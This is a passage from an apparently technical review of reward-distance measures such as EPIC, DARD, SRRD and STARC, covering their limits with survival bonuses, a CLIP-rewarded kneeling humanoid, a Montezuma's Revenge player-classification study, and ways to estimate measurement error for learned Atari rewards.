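The distances can also fail to reflect a survival bonus. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a constant reward of 0.02 per step is the same as shaping with a potential of −2 everywhere, so EPIC removes it. Removing it is correct if play never ends, as the theory assumes, but not if the game ends. The distance would reflect the bonus if the coverage distribution included steps after the end of the game, with both rewards set to zero on those steps.

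Studies outside Atari have used EPIC with images. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) applies it to rewards computed from several consecutive images. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to reward a simulated humanoid for kneeling. They used EPIC to compare the rewards from four sizes of CLIP with human labels. The distance fell smoothly as the models got larger, so it did not indicate at what size agents would start to succeed. Agents trained with the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while those trained with the largest always did.

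No published study appears to have used any of these distances to check a learned Atari reward against the game's score. The closest is an experiment by Nyanhongo and colleagues on human games of Montezuma's Revenge. They grouped the players by score as novice, moderate or expert, computed rewards from sets of games, and classified each reward by finding the most similar ones. With the game's own points as the reward, SRRD identified the right group 73.5 percent of the time, EPIC 70.1 percent, DARD 68.3 percent and a comparison without any canonical form 66.4 percent. The canonical forms therefore added only 1.9 to 7.1 percentage points. With rewards inferred from the players' behaviour, SRRD's accuracy was between 70.2 and 72.3 percent. Because the experiment tested how well the distances tell players apart, its results are weak evidence of whether a learned reward would train a good agent.

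STARC seems the most promising candidate for Atari, because its averages use only transitions that can happen. The experimenter would have to train one network to estimate $V$ for the score and another for the learned reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, the step these distances were meant to avoid. Random play also rarely reaches later levels, so the experimenter would need to start games from saved states throughout the recordings.

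An experimenter could estimate the method's error by adding known potential shaping to the game's score and measuring the distance between the original score and the shaped copy. The correct distance is zero, so any measured distance is error. If a learned reward is no farther from the score than the shaped copy is, it hasn't been shown to differ from the score.
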